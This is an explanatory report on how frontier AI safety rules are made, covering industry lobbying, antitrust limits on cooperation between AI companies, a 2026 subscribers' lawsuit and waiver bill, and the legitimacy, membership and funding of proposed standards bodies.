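Small companies lobby for weak rules too. Two of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned Cédric O, a former French official and critic of the technology industry who co-founded the AI start-up Mistral. He then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. The company is known for open-weight models, so it had a strong interest in the result, whatever the merits of its case.

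The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to research cited by Wei and colleagues. One trade association spent $25 million advertising the benefits of AI. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million and opposes strict AI laws. One of its first targets was the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

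Leading the Future's starting fund was more than thirty times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue for 2025. If money decides the outcome, weak rules seem a greater danger than excessive ones. But companies don't divide neatly into those for and against regulation. Brockman, who helped fund the campaign against strict laws, later joined Sam Altman in proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. The specific rules a company supports are therefore more informative than whether it says it supports regulation.

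### What competitors may agree

Antitrust law protects the public against one form of capture, because it limits what rivals can settle among themselves. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal "per se", meaning that no excuse will help. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm an agreement does to competition against its benefits for competition. For AI safety, the law looks roughly like this:

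| What AI companies might do together | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Ask Congress for a law that slows all of them down | Lawful |
| Warn one another about a jailbreak | Probably lawful if they share no prices or commercial plans |
| Write a voluntary safety test | Usually lawful if the process is fair |
| Agree to delay their next models | Risky, and possibly illegal per se |
| Refuse to do business with a company that fails a test | Risky, because it resembles a boycott |

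An agreement to delay models resembles an agreement to limit output, which companies have often used to raise prices. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable. If AI companies agreed to slow down because racing makes their models unsafe, they would be making a very similar argument.

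Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty about antitrust law also discourages harmless cooperation. Company lawyers can't quickly tell a researcher whether she may call a counterpart at a rival firm, and an official opinion from the government often takes months. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

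Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect adversarial distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The Just Security article recommends a bill that its writers helped to develop, so they have a stake in the problem looking serious. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a private lawyer, is less worried and thinks that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests.

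### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown and his rivals publicly supported it. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable.

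The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to "private self-serving agreements" that would leave AI safety under the control of the most powerful companies. The subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their dispute is about who should take part in making the rules, as well as about the price of a chatbot.

The case looks difficult to win because the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and courts usually require more than similar statements or behaviour. Executives who praise an idea in public may still compete as hard as before. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and it could make company lawyers more cautious about ordinary safety discussions.

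### Should the companies get a waiver?

Amodei's September essay had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it had to wait for one. Congress was already considering such a waiver. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. In July, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

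The bill covers serious dangers such as weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states and loss of human control. It would let companies share information about these dangers and agree to delay training or releasing a model, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned delay. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety.

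Google, which would be one of the bill's main beneficiaries, endorsed it in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). Google's interest doesn't make the bill a bad one, since a disinterested drafter would probably protect warnings about jailbreaks in much the same way. Congress did something similar for cybersecurity in 2015, and the bill bars companies from using the protection to fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts.

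The protection for delays is more troubling. The bill doesn't repeat those explicit limits for delays, and instead relies on companies having to prove their motive. They must notify the Justice Department but don't have to wait for its approval, and the department must keep the notice secret from the public. Three large companies could therefore agree on a delay that also suited their product plans, and smaller rivals might never find out. Secrecy is justified while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but a disinterested drafter would probably require publication once the danger had passed. The bill has no such rule, and the companies benefit from that.

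The government could still go to court to stop a delay that would probably make AI more dangerous overall. An earlier amendment, which Representative Bob Latta filed with the House Rules Committee, gave officials more control. Companies would have lost their protection if the Attorney General or the FTC found them acting in bad faith or competing unfairly.

Most of the antitrust specialists surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the government. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and doesn't name its members or say how many replied. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors, as the steel tube makers did. Another thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against competition at all. A third wanted regulation in advance instead,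 because the main AI developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

Guidance would be quicker than a law and easier to correct. But as Just Security points out, it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and the September lawsuit came from private plaintiffs.

People who otherwise disagree about regulation are also suspicious of the companies' request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a "ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible,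 because a company that sincerely feared a race would want a law to stop it, and might want permission to slow down with its rivals until Congress passed one.

Government supervision would reduce both the legal risk and the danger of capture. Courts have protected many stock exchange rules from antitrust lawsuits because the SEC oversees the exchanges and can change those rules. Hassabis's original plan might have given an AI standards body a similar defence, but the three companies gave up that possibility when they went ahead without government oversight.

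## What would make rules from a small group legitimate?

Government oversight might protect an AI standards body in court, but it wouldn't give the people who write the rules the right to decide how much danger everyone else should live with. Supporters of small expert groups point out that the members know more than anyone else and that time is short. Critics think the people who bear a risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable.

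### Expertise and urgency

A competent test that stops an AI model from helping a criminal make a virus protects the people who might catch it, whoever wrote the test. A vote can't show whether a model can explain how to grow the virus, and a formal committee may need up to three years to finish a standard, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models. If people at risk could choose between a good test from six companies this year and a more representative one in three years, most would sensibly choose the first.

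Hassabis thinks AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it, and he wants a technical body that could revise its tests every quarter. He accepts that some questions, such as what values people want to live by, "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". But he expects society to take up those questions after the technical ones, even though the first safety test already requires deciding how much risk is acceptable.

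Knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone authority over them. The philosopher David Estlund puts the objection to the expert in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon knows better than a patient how often an operation causes a stroke, but the patient decides whether to have the operation. The patient can also find another surgeon, whereas nobody can opt out of a pandemic.

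Urgency is a good reason to let a small group write the first rules, but a much weaker reason to leave that group in charge once others have had time to join.

### Consent to risk

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. If this principle also covered AI companies, billions of people would have a say in every release. If each of them had a veto, nobody could release anything, and giving a veto to everyone affected would also stop people from doing ordinary things like driving.

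The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offered a more workable version in 2003. He argued that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, and that only a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage can override that right. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars and buses. By this standard, an AI company that earns billions from a model while spreading the danger across the world would have to show that the people in danger gain enough too, and those people should have a say in judging whether they do.

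The public may judge risks differently from engineers. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates and benefits of activities such as skiing and flying, and estimated that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose the activity themselves. Psychologists later found that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of this pattern. A company that counts only expected deaths could therefore set a limit that most people would reject even if they understood the figures.

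OpenAI accepted much of this argument in its June 2026 plan for a national law, writing that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. Khan replies that lawmakers would then need to be able to develop their own policies, because only approving companies' proposals would not let society choose its own course. If only the people who wrote a proposal understand it, a vote on it is weak evidence of consent.

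### A biological threshold

Experts are much better than the public at finding out whether a test detects a dangerous ability, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger is tolerable. The two questions are hard to separate in practice, as the most widely shared threshold in frontier AI shows.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a threshold that all six members use, with slightly different wording. A model crosses it if it can give people with limited scientific expertise significantly more help than other available resources in obtaining, producing or deploying biological threats.

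| Part of the threshold | What experts can measure | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Significantly" | How much more often people succeed with the model | How large an increase is too large |
| People with limited expertise | How success varies with training, money and time | Which attackers to guard against first |
| Compared with other resources | What people can do with textbooks and search engines | Whether to compare with today's tools or those of an earlier year |

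Suppose testers give 200 novices a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Of the 100 who have only the internet, 5 succeed, compared with 12 of the 100 who also have the model. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 8, so the model may make no difference or raise the success rate by almost 15 points.

By the usual scientific convention, this trial hasn't shown that the model helps. Scientists use that convention to avoid announcing false discoveries, but here a false reassurance could be much worse than a false discovery. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Even the statistical part of the test therefore includes a value judgement.

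Let p be the probability that the model really is dangerous, H the harm from releasing it if it is, and B the benefit lost by holding it back if it isn't. Holding it back is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B/(B + H).

Someone who thinks the harm is nine times as large as the benefit should hold the model back if p is above 10%, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as large should do so if p is above 1%. If they agree about every measurement and estimate p at 5% from the evidence, the first person releases the model and the second doesn't.

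The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what counts as "significant", and suggests that they try to agree. In May 2025 their thresholds still differed. Amazon's referred to help that would let a non-expert "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Anthropic's was based on an attacker with a basic scientific background, enough money and up to a year to work. Google's required a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties.

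Companies mostly avoid stating a maximum probability of disaster, partly because nobody can yet estimate it reliably. An explicit limit would also require difficult discussions about values. But a capability threshold also reflects a choice about tolerable risk, even if nobody writes the number down. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends including "stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle" in such discussions, but its examples are developers, deployers and regulators. That leaves out people who never use AI but could catch a virus made with its help.

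Aviation separates the two questions better. American and European regulators expect the chance of a catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems to be below about one in a billion per flight hour, and engineers must then show that a design meets that limit. AI isn't ready for such a precise number, but a legislature could decide which attackers to guard against, which year's tools to compare with, and how cautious to be when the evidence is unclear. It could leave the design of the test to virologists.

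### What the public accepts

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. In December 2025, each person chose nine times between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms developed them, and whether they were national or international.

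In the experiment, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points more likely if it came from governments. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Most people seem to care more about what a rule is for than about who writes it, which is encouraging for a small group whose rules are strict. However, the experiment didn't include a mixed body such as FINRA as an option, or any questions about engineered viruses.

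Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, a good education and professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Nearly everyone who drafts AI standards belongs to that group, so their sense of tolerable risk may be a poor guide to the public's.

In two American polls, about six in ten voters chose government to set AI safety standards or oversee AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 61% chose some part of government to oversee AI (26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president). The technology industry was the most popular single option, with 28%, and others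 wanted no regulation.

The best support for industry coalitions comes from a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Of the American adults surveyed, 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies and 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set (respondents could evidently choose both). Only 16% wanted each company to make its own. 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests before release, while 48% wanted the government to run them and 37% wanted each company to.

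Many people still suspect the companies' motives. Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults in June 2026, during the government's dispute with Anthropic. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 43% thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protect the public. If the government and a company disagreed about safety, 49% would give the government the final say and 16% the company. Democrats and Republicans supported the government at almost equal rates, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

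This doesn't mean people trust the government to regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats had become the more doubtful party by February, when a Republican was president. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia trust their governments most to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

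Taken together, the American polls suggest that the public would accept companies jointly drafting rules if independent experts ran the tests and the government made the final decision. But polls can't determine where to set a biological threshold. When Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

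### Who is missing

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum and all three founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI are American companies or belong to one. On 22 September 2026, as Stan notes, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Two days later, news broke that the three companies planned to go ahead with the authority without any government involved.

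Workers are also missing. The Forum's board has no seat for ordinary staff at AI companies, more than 1,100 of whom signed the July letter, or for people in other industries whose employers are replacing them with AI. (Trade unions do have a voice at JTC 21, the European standards committee.)

Open-weight developers know what happens when strangers modify a model after release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) warns that a complex certification process would be much harder for them and for start-ups than for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

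People harmed by AI systems also know things that a laboratory test can miss. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a security video. A test of the software's accuracy couldn't have shown that officers would rely so heavily on a weak match. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition alone.

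People like Williams should have a say in which harms a safety body works on, because that choice determines whether anyone examines the harms that affect them. They don't need to be involved in every decision. Williams wouldn't have much to add to a virology test, and a committee that included everyone on every question would lose the speed that makes small groups useful.

### Choosing the people

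Drawing names at random can stop a small group from choosing its own successors. The IETF does this for the ten voting members of the committee that picks its leaders. They come from volunteers who have recently taken part in the IETF's work, and no more than two may have the same employer. The organisers announce the formula in advance and use public random numbers, such as lottery results, so anyone can check the draw.

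A random draw can't add views that the pool lacks. Ten people drawn from the forty or so founders of AI safety bodies would probably still tend to make the same mistakes. Questions about tolerable risk need a wider pool. In Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 randomly chosen people heard evidence on abortion and recommended changing the law in 2017, and 66% of voters approved the change the following year. France held a similar convention on climate change with 150 people, but the government dropped or weakened many of their proposals. An assembly that can only advise may end up making a decision that officials have already made look legitimate.

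Reserving most board seats for public members, as FINRA's rules do, gives outsiders real votes. But Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board moves away from public priorities. Part-time members also depend on staff to tell them what is going on.

Congress was stricter in 2002 when it created a board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Only two of its five members may be accountants. The board's staff proved to be the weak point. In 2015 an inspector left for the accounting firm KPMG and took a confidential list of audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff used leaked information to revise their records of past audits, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

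A waiting period makes such moves harder. For one year after leaving the regulator, senior bank examiners in the United States can't take a job at a bank they recently supervised. The rule doesn't cover most junior examiners, though, or people who move from a bank to the regulator. In AI, a waiting period could also discourage good candidates. Nguyen and colleagues would combine conflict rules with scholarships and stable careers, so that evaluators have less reason to leave.

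### Challenging the rules

American agencies generally have to publish a draft rule, invite comments and explain their final decision. Khan thinks such a process would help prevent capture at an AI body that keeps updating its standards. Outsiders can find mistakes before a rule takes effect, but the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by the broadband industry. AI has since made plausible comments much easier to write.

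The IETF's practice of weighing objections instead of counting them is a good defence against this. Participants who think a group has ignored an objection can also appeal, first to the group's chair and then to successively higher bodies. But appeals take time, and a company could use them to delay a rule it dislikes. They can also come too late. By the time the EFF forced the W3C's vote on digital locks, the main browsers already supported them. An AI safety body would need to hear the most serious appeals on a short deadline, before a model's release.

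Rules could also expire unless someone renews them. A draft sent to the IETF expires after six months, which keeps abandoned proposals from looking current. But renewal can become a habit. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Khan also warns that a body that keeps changing its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. That danger would be smaller if a legislature had to renew any limit on risk.

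### Money and the three-part design

The American body that writes accounting standards used to rely partly on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms. Since 2002 listed companies have had to pay it a fee, so they can't punish it by withholding money. But secure funding doesn't protect a body from politicians. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress demanded that it loosen its rules on how banks value their assets, and it did so three weeks later.

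Nguyen and colleagues want a stricter separation for AI. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, so they know the government side of the problem well. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 crisis. In their design, separate organisations with separate budgets would do three jobs:

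- **Specifications:** A body with no industry money decides what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure:** AI companies pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering group such as MLCommons.
- **Evaluation:** Organisations that serve the public interest test the models. For example, RAND could provide national security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology could provide knowledge of civil rights.

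For a biological threshold, the first body would define what counts as dangerous help, the second would build the laboratory tasks and software, and the third would run the trial. The public would see a rating, the company would get confidential findings, and details that could help an attacker would stay classified. To stop companies from withdrawing when they disliked a result, each would sign a multi-year agreement covering funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones.

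Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want seats for public interest groups and allied governments, and protected funding for testing issues such as privacy. They think the body should mainly certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date. It should also say openly that its early results are provisional.

This design deals with the planned Authority's biggest problem, that companies would pay for and control the rules they have to follow. It also separates defining safety from measuring it, although the specifications body would still need a way to consult the public about tolerable risk. Seats for allied governments wouldn't obviously help people in Brazil or India, and companies that pay for the tools could still influence what is easy to measure.

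Nguyen and colleagues want no money generated by an AI company to influence the specifications, which may be the hardest part of their proposal to carry out. Money from Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz might not qualify, because both invested in Anthropic. Government money would qualify, but officials at the American testing centre already face questions about their independence from the White House. A fee that companies must pay by law, as in accounting, would break the rule but is probably the most practical choice, because no company could threaten to stop paying.

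Someone still has to write the first plan. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a "small coalition" of research, civil society and measurement organisations, working with companies and the government. This founding group would also be small, but its members would have less to gain from weak rules.

### Four bodies compared

These ratings reflect the position in early December 2026. Input covers everyone a rule affects, as well as the companies that must follow it.

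| Body | Input: who took part? | Process: how did they decide? | Output: how well do the rules work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | **Low.** Six large companies hold every board seat. Outside experts can only advise. | **Low to medium.** It publishes its reports and invited comments on its jailbreak scale, but members decide privately and outsiders have no appeal. | **Medium.** It has produced useful tests and a shared vocabulary, but no common limit on risk and no penalties. |
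| WHATWG | **Low to medium.** Anyone can suggest a change, but four browser makers have final control and users have no vote. | **Medium to high.** The text and most of the arguments are public, though editors decide what goes in. | **High.** Browsers follow the standard and pages work across them. It has served some disabled users less well. |
| JTC 21 | **Medium.** National bodies vote and civil society can speak, but companies have far more people and time. | **Medium.** It has public enquiries and formal votes, but keeps its working documents private. | **Low so far.** The first harmonised standard took 41 months, and none covers frontier risks. |
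| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned | **Low.** Three companies are designing it, and they had not settled its membership in September. | **Low so far.** The planning has been private, with no published draft or appeals procedure. | **Too early to rate.** It has not launched, and its enforcement powers are unknown. |
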